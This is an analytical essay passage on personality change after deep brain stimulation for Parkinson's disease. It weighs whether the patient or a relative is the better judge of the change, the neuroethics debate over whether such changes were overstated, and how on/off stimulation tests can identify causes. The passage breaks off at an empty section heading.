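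Finally, a clinic that warns a family about irritability may lead them to notice irritability that was already there. If so, reports should cluster around the changes the clinic mentioned. The existing evidence gives this explanation little support. In Brisbane, a psychiatrist saw every patient and caregiver before surgery, and the caregivers answered the same questions about impulsiveness and empathy five times in all. If watching for changes were enough to make caregivers report them, those ratings should have risen. A stricter test would be to film patients before and after surgery and have strangers rate the films without knowing when each was made, though the patients' movements might reveal this.

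### Who knows what about a person

The psychologist Simine Vazire asked more generally whether people or those close to them judge personality better. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), she proposed that the answer depends on how easily others can see the trait (its observability) and how good or bad it is to have (its evaluativeness). According to this self–other knowledge asymmetry model, people should judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism. Others should be more accurate on highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence, because few people can be objective about those in themselves.

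To test the model, Vazire had 165 participants rate themselves and collected ratings of each one from four friends and up to four strangers. Vazire also measured the traits with laboratory tasks, to have a standard that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the participant. Vazire's essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) describes the task for anxiety. Participants had to give a speech on what they liked and disliked about their bodies, in front of a stern experimenter who told them that experts would evaluate it. Coders then watched videos of the speeches for signs of anxiety, such as nervous movements of the hands and mouth.

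| Traits | Kind of trait | Whose ratings were more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, self-esteem | Hard to observe | The person's own |
| Assertiveness, talkativeness | Easy to observe | No difference |
| Intelligence, creativity | Highly evaluative | Friends' |

The middle row only partly supports the model, since Vazire had expected people who know someone well to be better judges of overt behaviour. *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, an earlier study by Vazire and Matthias Mehl, found a similar result. Volunteers wore a device that recorded snatches of sound from their daily lives for four days. Their own ratings and those of friends and family predicted the recorded behaviour about equally well overall. The volunteers were more accurate about how much they argued, and their friends and family were more accurate about how often the volunteers went to class.

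Friends' ratings were "accurate" in the sense that the people they rated as most intelligent tended to score highest on the tests. As absolute judgements the ratings were too kind, since friends rated people higher than people rated themselves. Vazire wrote in a column for the Association for Psychological Science that people's own ratings on such traits had almost no relationship to reality, because some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves. A patient who misjudges himself may therefore be rating himself too low rather than too high.

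The evidence is less clear for tactlessness and unkindness, the most common complaints after DBS. In *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, 248 people wore a sound recorder for a week and rated their personality at that moment four times a day. Observers rated the same moments from the recordings. According to Live Science's *People Don't Know When They're Being Jerks*, the two sets of ratings agreed much less on neuroticism and agreeableness than on other traits. The researchers, Jessie Sun and Vazire, suspect that people knew how anxious they felt but the listeners could not hear it. Kindness and rudeness ought to be audible, so the poor agreement on agreeableness suggests that people misjudge how they come across. The British Psychological Society points out that the listeners may instead have been wrong, because they heard only short clips and saw no faces.

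The model applies only partly to DBS patients. It concerns what people are like, whereas the dispute after surgery is about whether someone has changed. That difference can help the relative. A wife who has always thought too well of her husband can still notice that he has become worse, because the same bias affects both judgements. Her comparison becomes less reliable if the operation has changed her bias, for instance by ending her role as his nurse. The friends in Vazire's study were not caregivers, and nothing had happened to the participants' brains that might have damaged their insight. Parkinson's disease also stiffens the face and flattens the voice, so relatives have less to go on when they judge a patient's feelings. If surgery makes his face more mobile, his wife may mistake the livelier expression for a new mood. The patient's advantage in judging his inner traits is therefore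 larger than it was in the laboratory, provided he is still a competent judge of himself.

### The case for believing the relative

Whether he is still a competent judge is exactly what the argument for the relative calls into question. It runs as follows:

1. To tell whether he has changed, a patient must notice how he behaves now and compare it with how he used to behave.
2. The disease, the drugs or the stimulation may have impaired his ability to do this.
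3. If so, he would probably say that he had not changed even if he had.
4. His denial is therefore weak evidence that he has not changed.

Some invented figures show how much the argument proves. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a patient has changed. Among patients with good insight, 90 percent of those who have not changed deny changing, and so do 30 percent of those who have. A denial from such a patient lowers the probability of change to 25 percent (0.3 ÷ 1.2). Among patients with poor insight, suppose the figure is still 90 percent for those who have not changed but 80 percent for those who have. A denial from one of these patients lowers the probability only to 47 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.7), so the doctor learns almost nothing from it. But the denial does not raise the probability, so the argument does not justify treating it as a symptom.

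The description of how people judge themselves is plausible, but it makes self-knowledge sound like one ability that is either intact or lost. A patient can misjudge one trait and still judge another well. In the study by Rankin and colleagues, the patients with Alzheimer's disease had changed most in how dominant they were, and they judged that about as well as healthy people did, but they misjudged how submissive they were.

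The claim that his judgement may be impaired is easy to abuse, because it is true of almost anyone with electrodes in the brain. Florin and colleagues give some reason to suspect that patients as a group are overconfident, but an individual patient is entitled to be judged on evidence about himself. His disagreement with his wife is not that evidence. If the doctor infers that he lacks insight because he contradicts her, and then believes her because he lacks insight, the reasoning is circular. Better evidence would be that he misremembers something the doctor can check against a record, such as a bank statement, or that he confidently misjudges how he did on a test.

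Many patients do not make the expected denial, and some describe their own faults more fully than their relatives do. Even if a patient's insight is doubtful, the argument gives no reason to disbelieve him when he says he has become impatient.

Even if all the premises hold, they only justify disregarding the patient's denial. The wife's report still has to be judged on how much she has seen, how specific she is and whether anyone else has noticed the same thing.

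### The case for believing the patient

The opposing argument starts from what a relative cannot see:

1. Whether someone's character has changed depends partly on his motives and feelings.
2. Only he has direct access to them.
3. Relatives have interests of their own in how he behaves.
4. His account should therefore count for more than theirs.

A man who starts refusing invitations may have become indifferent to people, may be tired, or may finally be saying what he always wanted to say. His wife can't tell which from the refusals alone. But some traits consist mostly of how a person behaves and how that affects other people. Vazire gives the example of being funny, which depends on how others react, not on how the joker sees himself. Similarly, someone who regularly offends his guests is tactless even if he means well.

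People can also misjudge their own inner lives, despite having direct access to them. Vazire's essay lists ways healthy people do this, such as misinterpreting their emotional reactions and misremembering their past. Some inner traits are also unflattering, such as being insecure or too easily hurt, and other people can find such feelings easier to infer than the person finds them to admit. In a reply to comments published by the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire wrote that very close others are probably the best judges of these traits, though this was an opinion rather than a finding.

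Relatives have interests, but so does the patient, who may enjoy his new energy and not want anyone to reduce the current. An interest justifies checking a report but not rejecting it. Friends in Vazire's study were clearly biased in favour of the people they ranked, but still ranked them more accurately than those people ranked themselves. The burdened caregivers in Brisbane were partly responding to problems that independent tests also found.

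The conclusion is also broader than the premises, which support giving the patient the greater say about why he acts and how he feels, but not about how often he shouts.

### Anxiety, tactlessness and lost affection

Both arguments are much more convincing when applied to the right trait than to "personality" as a whole. So it is more useful to ask who is better placed to know about the particular change in dispute, and what further evidence would help.

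If a patient says he has felt calm since the operation and his wife says he has become anxious, the doctor should start by believing him about how he feels, unless he is obviously elated. His wife's observation still needs an explanation, and she may have noticed something important. Perhaps he paces because of involuntary movements, or has stopped driving and puts it down to preference. A second informant would not add much, because a son or daughter would also have to guess his feelings from the outside. Observing him give a stressful speech would be a poor test too, because Vazire's coders looked for nervous movements of the hands and mouth, and a patient's tremor or dyskinesia could easily pass for nerves. Asking him to rate his anxiety with the stimulation on and off, without telling him which was which, would show whether his calm depends on the current, though this test would still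 rely on his own report.

For tactlessness, his wife is likely to be a better witness than he is, because other people can see it and hardly anyone wants to admit to it. The main risk is that she calls him tactless because he has started to disagree with her. A second informant is therefore very useful, especially a colleague or old friend who sees him elsewhere and has not heard her opinion. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* describes KR, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who was unaware that her behaviour had changed. Her self-description did not match her current behaviour as judged by her daughter and by a caregiver at her assisted living facility, but it did match her earlier behaviour as judged by her daughter and son-in-law. The caregiver was not a relative, so it is harder to attribute the daughter's view of KR's current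 behaviour to an old quarrel.

A behavioural task could add evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion. In *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects*, 19 patients did a Go/NoGo task, in which they had to respond to one signal and hold back at another. With stimulation on, they reacted faster and responded more often when they should have held back. If a particular patient showed a large effect of this kind, his wife's report that he speaks before he thinks would become somewhat more believable. But responding hastily to a signal is very different from insulting someone. A more direct test would be to record him in conversation at two settings and ask listeners who did not know the settings to count the rude remarks. Even if they counted more with stimulation on, he could still be right that he meant no harm.

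Loss of affection is the hardest of the three to judge. A wife says that her husband no longer loves her, and he says that he does. Love is an inner state, which favours his account. But people badly want to believe that they love their spouses, which favours the account of someone close to him. The person closest to him is his wife, who is not neutral, because the dispute is about his love for her.

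He is the better judge of whether he still feels affection, but she can better tell whether he shows it. Both may be right, because a stiff face or a loss of initiative can hide a feeling from other people. He could still be wrong about the feeling, since people may find it hard to notice that they no longer feel something they used to. The patients with frontotemporal dementia rated themselves 15.5 points less cold-hearted than their relatives rated them. There were only 12 of them, and their disease destroys parts of the brain that DBS leaves in place, so this shows only that people can fail to notice such a loss.

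A second informant can help by describing how the patient treats other people. If he has also stopped asking after his grandchildren, apathy or a loss of empathy is more likely. If he is cold only towards his wife, the cause is probably their relationship. Switching the stimulator off for an hour would reveal little if the cause is a cut in dopamine medication, because that effect can take weeks to reverse. Such a cut seems to have been the cause for the French patient who lost interest in his friends. A test of recognising emotions in faces would show whether the patient can tell that his wife is upset, but not whether he minds, and no laboratory task measures whether he loves her.

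### Being right about the change and deciding on treatment

Even if the wife is right that her husband has become tactless, that does not entitle her or the doctor to have his settings changed. He may agree that he is blunter and accept it in exchange for being able to walk. Doctors usually let adults make such choices if they can understand the relevant information, weigh it and express a decision. People with good judgement can be wrong about their own characters and still make their own treatment decisions.

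His unawareness matters when it keeps him from recognizing a fact he needs to make the decision. If he is spending the couple's savings and cannot accept that he is, he cannot weigh that loss against the benefit to his movement. The doctor then has to assess whether he is able to make this particular decision. His wife's evidence is important here because she may be the only one who can produce the bank statements. If he only disagrees with her about whether he used to be more charming, his ability to decide is not in doubt.

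Conversely, a patient can be right that he feels better than ever and that his motives are his own, but still be unable to control what he does. The retired administrator who bought a sports car at auction knew best how his urges felt, but that did not show whether he could resist them.

A wife can protect her share of the money, ask for help or leave without having to prove that her husband's personality has changed. She can reasonably expect the clinic to look into what she reports. In Brisbane, concern from the patient, the caregiver or a clinician was enough to start a psychiatric review, and the team changed the stimulation if the review traced the symptoms to it. A caregiver could therefore start a review without controlling the stimulator.

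Couples can also prepare for the dispute before surgery, while both trust the patient's judgement. He can tell the clinic which changes he would want to know about and give his wife permission to report them. If he later withdraws that permission, the doctor has to work out whether he has reconsidered or is in the state he asked the clinic to watch for.

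## The charge that neuroethics overstated personality change

Much of the writing on how likely personality change is after deep brain stimulation (DBS) comes from neuroethics, the branch of ethics concerned with the brain and treatments that act on it. Kubu and colleagues trace a surge of articles to a 2008 paper in which Gisquet argued that DBS makes patients lose control in several areas of their lives. Other authors then asked whether DBS also threatens patients' identity.

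Ten years later, Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, accused the field of basing this debate on very little evidence. They wrote that it had become "an unchallenged narrative" that DBS changes personality, identity, agency (the capacity to act on one's own intentions), authenticity (being true to oneself), autonomy and self, which they abbreviated to PIAAAS. The journal *Neuroethics* published a series of replies, which the three answered together in 2020.

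Their argument can be set out like this:

1. Neuroethicists often write as if DBS were known to change patients' personality, identity or some other part of PIAAAS.
2. Few first-hand studies of patients support this, and none of those that do had a control group.
3. Neuroethicists often ignore these studies or take patients' remarks out of context.
4. Reports of such changes are extremely few compared with the number of people who have had DBS.
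5. Exaggerated claims may frighten patients away from an operation that would help them.
6. The debate is therefore a speculative bubble that needs deflating.

Gilbert and colleagues still regarded possible personality changes after DBS as a critical ethical concern, and they called for more research and better instruments.

"DBS causes personality changes" can mean that such changes sometimes happen or that they are a normal result of DBS. "Aspirin causes stomach bleeding" is true in the first sense, even though most people who take aspirin never bleed. A philosopher who asks whether doctors should obey a patient whose values changed under stimulation needs only one well-documented case to show that this can happen. But presenting such changes as normal requires knowing how often they occur, which case reports cannot show, however many there are.

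### What the review counted

Gilbert and colleagues reviewed more than 1,535 articles and found 64 that reported first-hand on patients, from interviews, clinical studies or new cases. They judged that 43 of the 64 did not support a direct link between DBS and PIAAAS, and that another 13 offered only marginal evidence or single cases. They found significant evidence in the other eight, or 12.5 percent. Those eight articles covered 168 patients, and none compared the patients with a control group.

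The eight articles in Gilbert and colleagues' table draw on only six groups of patients. For example, *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* and *Neurosurgery in Parkinson's disease*, the two French articles of 2006, describe the same interviews. Among the others, Lewis and colleagues asked about "personality" without defining it, and Pham and colleagues, in their 2015 study, followed their patients for only three months. So the claim that the debate has a small empirical base, if anything, understates how limited the evidence is.

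The 43 articles are harder to interpret. Researchers may fail to support a link because they looked for a change and found none, or because they measured tremor and mood but not personality. Only the studies that looked for a change are evidence against one, and the total doesn't show how many of the 43 did.

The search may have missed relevant studies. Bluhm and Cabrera objected that its terms had severely restricted the results and left out interview studies of patients' experiences, according to the summary of their reply in Gilbert and colleagues' 2020 answer. A neurologist who reports that a patient became hypomanic has no reason to mention authenticity or autonomy, but philosophers often use these words. A search for them therefore finds theoretical articles more easily than clinical ones and makes the imbalance between the two look larger than it is.

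Gilbert and colleagues answered that they had acknowledged this limitation and had not attempted a systematic review. That is a fair defence of their conduct, but it weakens their conclusion. They can show that the evidence they found was poor, but without a systematic search they cannot rule out better evidence that they missed.

### The 168 patients and the 150,000 implants

Gilbert and colleagues also compared the 168 patients with the 150,000 or more people who had received DBS, and concluded that the number of reported changes was extremely low. 168 patients are 0.11 percent of 150,000, and not all of the 168 had reported a change.

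This comparison does not show how often patients change. The 168 were people whom researchers had studied and written about. Nobody had published anything about the personalities of most of the others. Many were probably never asked about changes, so they cannot be counted as unchanged.

To estimate a rate, researchers have to divide the number of patients who report a change by the number who answered the question. In the study by Lewis and colleagues, six out of 27 patients reported a change, or 22 percent, which would mean 33,000 out of 150,000 people. This figure is not reliable either. With only 27 patients, the 95 percent interval runs from about 11 to 41 percent, or roughly 16,000 to 61,000 people. The question was also vague, and these patients may not have been typical. But the estimate is far enough from one in 900 to show that the one in 900 figure means little.

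A patient may answer no and still seem changed to others, as the caregivers' answers in the same study showed. Gilbert and colleagues complained in 2018 that researchers rarely ask relatives. This weakens their comparison, because the published reports miss changes that only a relative noticed.

Some of their critics nevertheless accepted that the changes are rare. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree that the available evidence points to "relatively rare effects", which attract philosophers because they raise complex questions. But the article also reproduces a ranking of medical evidence from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, which rates surveys of local random samples as the best evidence of how common a problem is. None of the DBS studies described so far surveyed a random sample of patients. The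 small number of reported changes therefore doesn't establish that such changes are rare.

Snoek and colleagues, whose reply Gilbert and colleagues also summarise, argued that even a small risk of such changes matters ethically. They are right, since a candidate for surgery may reasonably worry more about a one-in-a-thousand chance of gambling away the family home than about the same chance of a skin rash. But the rate still matters, because someone who would accept a risk of one in a thousand might refuse a risk of one in five.

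### "I feel like an electric doll"

The accusation that neuroethicists misused their sources is based largely on a few remarks from the French interviews. Patients had said "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll". Baylis, among others, used the second remark in discussing whether DBS threatens a person's agency. Gilbert and colleagues pointed out that the French team had classified such remarks as altered body image, and had suggested that some patients found it psychologically difficult to accept the implanted material. The wording of the remarks also differs between the team's two published versions. The patients presumably spoke French, so English readers who interpret the exact words are relying on a translation.

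Snoek and colleagues replied that body image and agency are connected because people act through their bodies, so a patient who experiences his body as a machine may also feel less able to act for himself. Gilbert and colleagues agreed that the two are connected in general but maintained that these patients were talking about having electrodes and a pulse generator inside them. They added that the only way to find out what the patients meant would be to read the full transcripts or interview them again.

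The patient's phrase "electric doll" could mean "there is a battery in my chest" or "something else is moving me", and the phrase alone is not enough to tell which. The French team had heard the whole conversation, so its classification deserves more weight than a philosopher's guess, but it does not rule out that the patient also felt controlled. The remark is weak evidence that any patient feels directed by the device, but it is a good reason to ask other patients whether they do.

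How often ethicists misuse such remarks is a separate question. Snoek and colleagues said that Gilbert and colleagues had given little evidence of selective or exaggerated quotation, while Kubu and colleagues thought that Gilbert's group had clearly documented it in several articles. Several articles are enough to justify a warning, but not a conclusion about the whole field. Gilbert and colleagues relied on examples, which is much the same fault that they found in others. To judge the field, someone would have to take a defined set of theoretical articles, check every claim about patients against its source, and report how many were wrong.

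Kubu and colleagues show how a clinician might reread two such quotations from an earlier interview study led by Gilbert. One patient said "I wasn't me", but also knew that the stimulation had been turned up that day and that the problem was "fixable". Kubu and colleagues regard this as a side effect rather than a lasting change of personality. Another patient described fits of uncontrollable emotion and a feeling of having lost their true self. Kubu and colleagues suggest that a panic attack or an effect of Parkinson's disease could explain this, and note that the quotation does not show whether the trouble began suddenly after stimulation or developed slowly.

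The first rereading is convincing because the patient explained the timing. The second is only a list of possibilities, as Kubu and colleagues recognise. But they are too confident when they say that such side effects disappear once the team changes the stimulation. Adrian, the Dutch patient who embarrassed his wife at parties, could not have a different setting without his compulsions coming back, so the couple had to live with a change that was reversible in principle.

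### Case reports and trials

Gilbert and colleagues gave little weight to case reports and recommended randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance. Bluhm and Cabrera defended case reports, arguing that they reveal important features of a change and help ethicists see what is at stake. They also argued that trials are bad at finding rare side effects and do not explain what shapes a patient's experience. They added that knowing how often a change occurs reveals little about its nature or how to help someone cope with it.

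Small trials can miss rare effects. Suppose that a serious change occurs in 1 percent of patients without stimulation and 2 percent with it. A trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, but the EARLYSTIM trial had only 251 in total.

In their reply, Gilbert and colleagues accepted that detecting a rare effect depends on sample size. They added that if some changes are rare, this might itself show a bubble in how the literature portrayed their prevalence. Rarity would show this only if ethicists had said that the changes were common. An author who uses one patient's hypomania to ask who is responsible for the patient's actions makes no claim about how common such changes are.

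They also denied ranking qualitative research below quantitative research. They wrote that interviews and case reports are fundamental for understanding what changes are like and how they affect patients and caregivers, but cannot establish what caused the changes. This distinction is sensible, though a case report can provide some evidence about cause if the behaviour repeatedly appears when the current is turned on and disappears when it is turned off.

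Their definition of a cause is much too strict. They propose to test whether DBS is necessary for a change, so that the change never occurs without it, or sufficient, so that the change always occurs with it. If it is neither, they call it "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the change without producing it. By that standard, dopamine agonists do not cause compulsive gambling, since most people who take them do not gamble compulsively and many people who do have never taken them. Smoking would not cause lung cancer either. Medical researchers normally count a treatment as a cause if it makes an outcome more likely, even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

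### Six concepts under one label

Snoek and colleagues' complaint that the acronym lumps six concepts together also applies to how the studies were counted. Their example is a paper by de Haan on patients with OCD, which describes changes in how patients experience themselves, relate to the world and reflect on what they do. Gilbert and colleagues had found no direct conclusion about PIAAAS in it. Someone who counts a changed experience of oneself as a change in the self would have added it to the supporting studies.

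In 2020, Gilbert and colleagues explained that they had never meant PIAAAS as a single concept. It stands for changes in personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy "and/or" self, and a person can change in one of these respects without changing in another. But if a change in any of the six counts as PIAAAS, the negative studies are less informative, because finding no change in personality traits shows nothing about the other five.

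In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh (2020) makes the same objection to their critics Bluhm and colleagues, whose later article also puts several concepts under one umbrella term. Pugh argues that this makes it hard to distinguish the kinds of cases and concerns that Bluhm and colleagues wanted to highlight.

Another difficulty is that some of the concepts are partly normative, meaning they involve a judgement about what is good or right as well as a description. Erler (2019), in *Discussions of DBS in Neuroethics*, welcomed the call for a sounder empirical basis but objected to the suggestion that such concepts are second-rate. He argued that researchers can investigate some versions of identity, authenticity and autonomy empirically, but that other versions contain a value judgement that no measurement can replace. On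 his account, anyone who insists on replacing the latter with terms from neuroscience or social science assumes reductionism, the view that moral concepts can be translated into scientific ones without loss. This view is controversial in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what makes them true.

Suppose a patient under stimulation buys a sports car, which would have appalled him before surgery. A psychologist can find out whether he considered the cost, whether he still wants the car a month later and whether the wish fades at a lower setting. But these findings don't establish how much he must have reflected for the purchase to count as his own decision. That depends partly on why we are asking, for instance to decide whether the dealer should take the car back or whether the doctor should reduce the current.

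Erler is right about this, but an ethicist who says that DBS reduces patients' autonomy still needs facts about patients, whatever standard of autonomy she prefers. In another reply, Zuk and Lázaro-Muñoz tried to connect concepts of autonomy with evidence about patients. They proposed a questionnaire that would score three aspects of autonomy, based on traditional, experiential and relational accounts, and would factor the patient's own view of autonomy into the total. Gilbert and colleagues welcomed such efforts. But a total score would bring back the problem with the acronym if a gain in one aspect could hide a loss in another.

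### Testing an ethical worry on patients

Kubu and colleagues drew a different lesson from the dispute, which they compared to the divide between the humanities and the sciences that C. P. Snow described in 1959. They recommended pragmatism, a philosophical tradition that treats moral concerns and their proposed solutions as hypotheses to test against experience. In practice, philosophers, clinicians, patients and families would investigate a worry together. Kubu and colleagues particularly wanted ethicists to work with clinicians, because reading about patients is very different from treating hundreds of them.

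They had already taken this approach to Gisquet's claim that DBS takes away control. Before surgery, patients named the symptoms they most wanted to control and the things they most wanted to do, such as keeping a job or going to a grandson's football games. They marked on a line how much control they had over each, and over their lives in general. After surgery, all three kinds of control had improved significantly.

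Within three months, most patients also ranked their goals in a different order. Patients whose symptom rankings changed more tended to improve more, apparently because other symptoms became more pressing once the worst was under control. Activity rankings changed less, and these changes were not significantly related to improvement. Kubu and colleagues concluded that DBS had not changed what the patients valued most. That is plausible, though a list of favourite activities would not show whether someone had become less honest or less kind.

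These results are good evidence that patients do not generally feel less in control after DBS. They do not refute the accounts of overridden autonomy that Mosley and colleagues collected, since a man can gain control of his tremor and still start spending compulsively.

Kubu and colleagues also described a pilot study in which they asked 34 patients about personality changes during routine assessments before and after surgery. Many saw significant changes from Parkinson's disease, and fewer saw changes from DBS. Those who noticed changes described the effects of the disease as more negative and those of DBS as more positive. This fits the view that the illness alters people more than the treatment does. But most patients had lived with the disease much longer than with the stimulator, and the pilot data came only from patients.

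### Whether the cause matters

Pugh and colleagues questioned how much it matters whether stimulation causes the changes directly. A patient may become more assertive because current reaches a particular circuit, or because he can walk again and no longer depends on his wife. In their view, either change could matter morally, and it is more important to ask how much it matters and why. In another reply, Gaillard made a related distinction between DBS as a direct action on the brain and DBS as a medical treatment that changes how a patient lives. Ethicists who attend to only one will talk past those who attend to the other.

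Pugh and colleagues' main argument is that knowing whether DBS directly alters personality would seldom affect the decision to operate. Patients would need to know this if they could choose another treatment that was as safe and effective but did not directly alter personality. Few have such an alternative, because doctors usually offer DBS when other treatments have failed.

One could object that DBS then raises no special ethical problem, because any treatment that transforms a patient's life could change him indirectly. Pugh and colleagues reply that DBS is still different because it is adjustable and reversible and, unlike most drugs, often acts continuously. A patient on pills decides at each dose whether to continue, often when the last dose has partly worn off. A patient with a stimulator has to take a deliberate step to stop, so he makes decisions about the treatment while it is influencing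 him.

The argument works for the decision to have surgery but not for the treatment that follows. If a wife reports that her husband has become reckless, the doctor needs to know the cause to decide whether to move the stimulation, adjust the medication or suggest counselling. Gilbert and colleagues similarly say that knowing the cause would be of great clinical significance, because teams can now steer the current or reposition the electrode. They also deny having said that a change matters only if DBS causes it directly, so the two sides disagree less on that question than their articles suggest.

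Pugh and colleagues also defended an article some of them had written on DBS for anorexia nervosa, which Gilbert and colleagues had listed among those that did not accurately reflect first-hand studies. Pugh and colleagues replied that no such studies existed when the article was written. It had instead reasoned from mechanisms, asking what would follow if a given theory of the illness were true and surgeons stimulated the corresponding part of the brain.

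They saw no particular threat to autonomy or authenticity if anorexia is a problem of compulsive wants and stimulation strengthens the patient's control over them. If it is a disorder of emotion and stimulation dulls unpleasant feelings, a patient might wonder whether her new mood is really hers. If stimulation of the nucleus accumbens makes food rewarding while she still doesn't want to eat, her desires could conflict with her values.

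Pugh and colleagues concluded that DBS for psychiatric disorders can either help or hinder authenticity. They found some support for this in later interviews by de Haan and colleagues with OCD patients, whose electrodes were in the same nucleus. The patients' mixed answers fit the conclusion, but a prediction that allows both outcomes is easy to confirm, and Pugh and colleagues do not claim that the interviews prove them right.

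Researchers can use this kind of reasoning to decide what to look for before the first patients are treated, but not to estimate how often anything happens. The Oxford ranking puts it at the lowest level for judging benefits and common harms, and does not include it for judging how common a problem is. For DBS in Parkinson's disease, where doctors have treated many thousands of patients, Pugh and colleagues agree that ethicists should now rely on proper studies.

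### The fear of a useful operation

Gilbert and colleagues worry that exaggerated claims will lead patients to refuse DBS. In 2020, they wrote that researchers who make unsubstantiated claims in the neuroethics literature bear great responsibility if patients delay or decline surgery because of those claims. Kubu and colleagues shared this concern and feared that such claims could also damage the reputation of clinicians who offer DBS and reduce funding for new trials.

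The harm would be serious, because a patient who refuses surgery over a false belief may give up several hours a day of better movement. But neither team reports how many patients have refused for this reason, or whether candidates for surgery ever come across neuroethics. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the media could carry the claims to the public. To investigate, a clinic could ask people who decline surgery what they were afraid of and where they had heard about it.

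Too little warning also does harm. The woman in Cavallieri and colleagues' review was unprepared when her husband turned violent. A clinic that avoided the phrase "change of personality" for fear of alarming people could leave other families unprepared too.

Gilbert and colleagues also wrote that ethical recommendations should rest on "epistemic certainties". Their example was frontal lobectomy, the removal of part of the frontal lobes, which authorities restricted after studies showed its risks. Near certainty may be a reasonable standard for banning an operation, but it is too high for a warning, since doctors routinely tell patients about possible side effects before anyone knows exactly how common they are.

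### Studies since 2018

The charge has influenced later research. In *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*, the article on the Melbourne interviews, Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2020) give the sensationalism of the earlier debate as a reason to ask patients and caregivers directly. Four later studies, by Brezovar, Levy, Merner, Scharfenort and their colleagues, included 141 patients with DBS in total, nearly as many as the eight articles that Gilbert and colleagues considered significant. This time, every study compared the patients' ratings with ratings from their relatives or care partners.

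Their results do not support the idea that changes are extremely rare. Caregivers in the Slovenian study reported some declines in more than 30 percent of patients, and even in the more reassuring study by Merner and colleagues, at least four of the 49 patients declined on a characteristic they valued. Some of the apparent losses must be due to measurement error or to Parkinson's disease, and none of these samples was random. But these errors would have to be very large to bring the figures down to one in 900.

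The new studies also show that some ethicists were wrong to concentrate on harm. Discussing only threats to the self leaves out the patients in Cleveland who became more like the people they wanted to be, and the families in Melbourne who felt they had someone back.

Starke and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, reviewed interview research on brain devices and found a critical gap in research on agency, self-perception and personal identity. The existing interviews, including those with the troubled couples whom Mosley and colleagues selected, contain little evidence that DBS makes patients lose their identity. The charge of overstatement is therefore strongest against claims that it does, and weaker against claims that stimulation can make some patients impulsive or interfere with their self-control, which ethicists could have supported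 with clinical reports of hypomania and compulsive behaviour.

Gilbert and colleagues had themselves become more cautious by 2020. They recommended an "agnostic view" on whether DBS causes unintended changes, and warned against endorsing either conclusion without replicable data. They also asked researchers to state how large the changes are, how long they last and what doctors can do about them, rather than just saying that DBS may change people. The four later studies begin to answer the question about size. But none of them randomly assigned patients to receive stimulation or not, so the 2018 complaint about missing control groups also applies to them.

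## Whether stimulation causes the reported changes

Even if a patient and his wife agree that he has become impatient since the operation, and their questionnaire answers support this, the stimulation may not be the cause. Researchers need a control group to separate its effects from other possible causes, and most of the studies described so far lacked one.

### Six possible causes

The current may change the patient by acting on the tissue the surgeon targeted or by spreading to nearby tissue involved in emotion and inhibition. Inserting the electrode also damages a little of the brain, even if the current is never turned on. The other possible causes are the lower dose of dopamine medication, the progression of Parkinson's disease, and the patient's new life after sudden relief from symptoms. Several of these causes may affect the same patient, but their effects should differ in timing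 and in what reverses them.

| Possible cause | When the change should appear | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Current in the intended target | After the team turns the current on or up | Less current, usually at some cost to movement |
| Current in neighbouring tissue | After the team turns the current on or up | Moving the current, with movement still improved |
| Damage from inserting the electrode | Straight after surgery, even with no current | Healing, but not new settings |
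| Lower dose of medication | In the weeks after the cut | A higher dose |
| Progression of the disease | Gradually, and also in patients without DBS | Probably nothing |
| Life after sudden relief | Over weeks or months | Time or counselling, but not an hour without current |

There is some evidence that medication plays a role. Gilbert and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Lhommée's group, which suggests that cutting the medication dose after surgery probably caused the personality changes in its patients. The French patient who lost interest in his friends and regained it on a dopamine agonist fits this explanation.

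Patients may also report a change because they expect one. Sham stimulation, in which the electrodes are in place but deliver no current, would test this. Pugh and colleagues say that if patients given sham stimulation reported as many changes as those given real stimulation, the current would probably not be the cause.

### Switching the stimulator on and off

Clinicians can turn the stimulation off and on again, so researchers can compare the same patient with and without it. Pugh and colleagues describe three possible results of this comparison once expectation has been ruled out as a cause. The remaining explanations are that stimulation changes the patient directly or that he changes because his symptoms have improved. In all three results, the personality change is absent when the stimulation is off.

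| With stimulation on | What the result suggests |
|---|---|
| No benefit, but a personality change | Stimulation causes the change directly |
| Benefit, but no personality change | Relief does not have to change a person |
| Benefit and a personality change | Either explanation could be right |

Suppose a woman becomes irritable at a stimulation setting that doesn't relieve her stiffness, and calms down when the current is turned off. Her irritability can't be a reaction to feeling less stiff, so the stimulation probably caused it.

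If a woman moves much better with stimulation on and is as patient as ever, relief from her symptoms evidently has not changed her character. Her case weakens the idea that relief explains the reported personality changes, but does not refute it, since other patients may react differently to recovery.

A patient may move better and become irritable when the current is on, and lose both effects when it is off. The current may be acting on her emotions directly, or she may be irritable because she can now do things for herself and resents her husband's help. Pugh and colleagues think many patients fit this pattern, since reported changes often accompany a good motor result. They also think that comparing patients with the current on and off cannot show which explanation is right.

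The speed of a personality change may narrow the possible causes. If a patient becomes irritable within minutes of stimulation, gradual changes in her marriage cannot be the reason, though the immediate experience of moving freely might be.

The change may also persist when the current is off. Gilbert and colleagues object that researchers cannot assume that personality changes switch on and off instantly. Stimulation may alter the connections between nerve cells in ways that last after the current stops, and changes to drugs that a patient has taken for decades make the cause even harder to identify. So a man who is still tactless after an hour without current may have become tactless through months of stimulation. An hour with the current on may also be too short to produce a change that takes months. A brief test is therefore better suited to moods and impulses than to traits.

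### Steering the current

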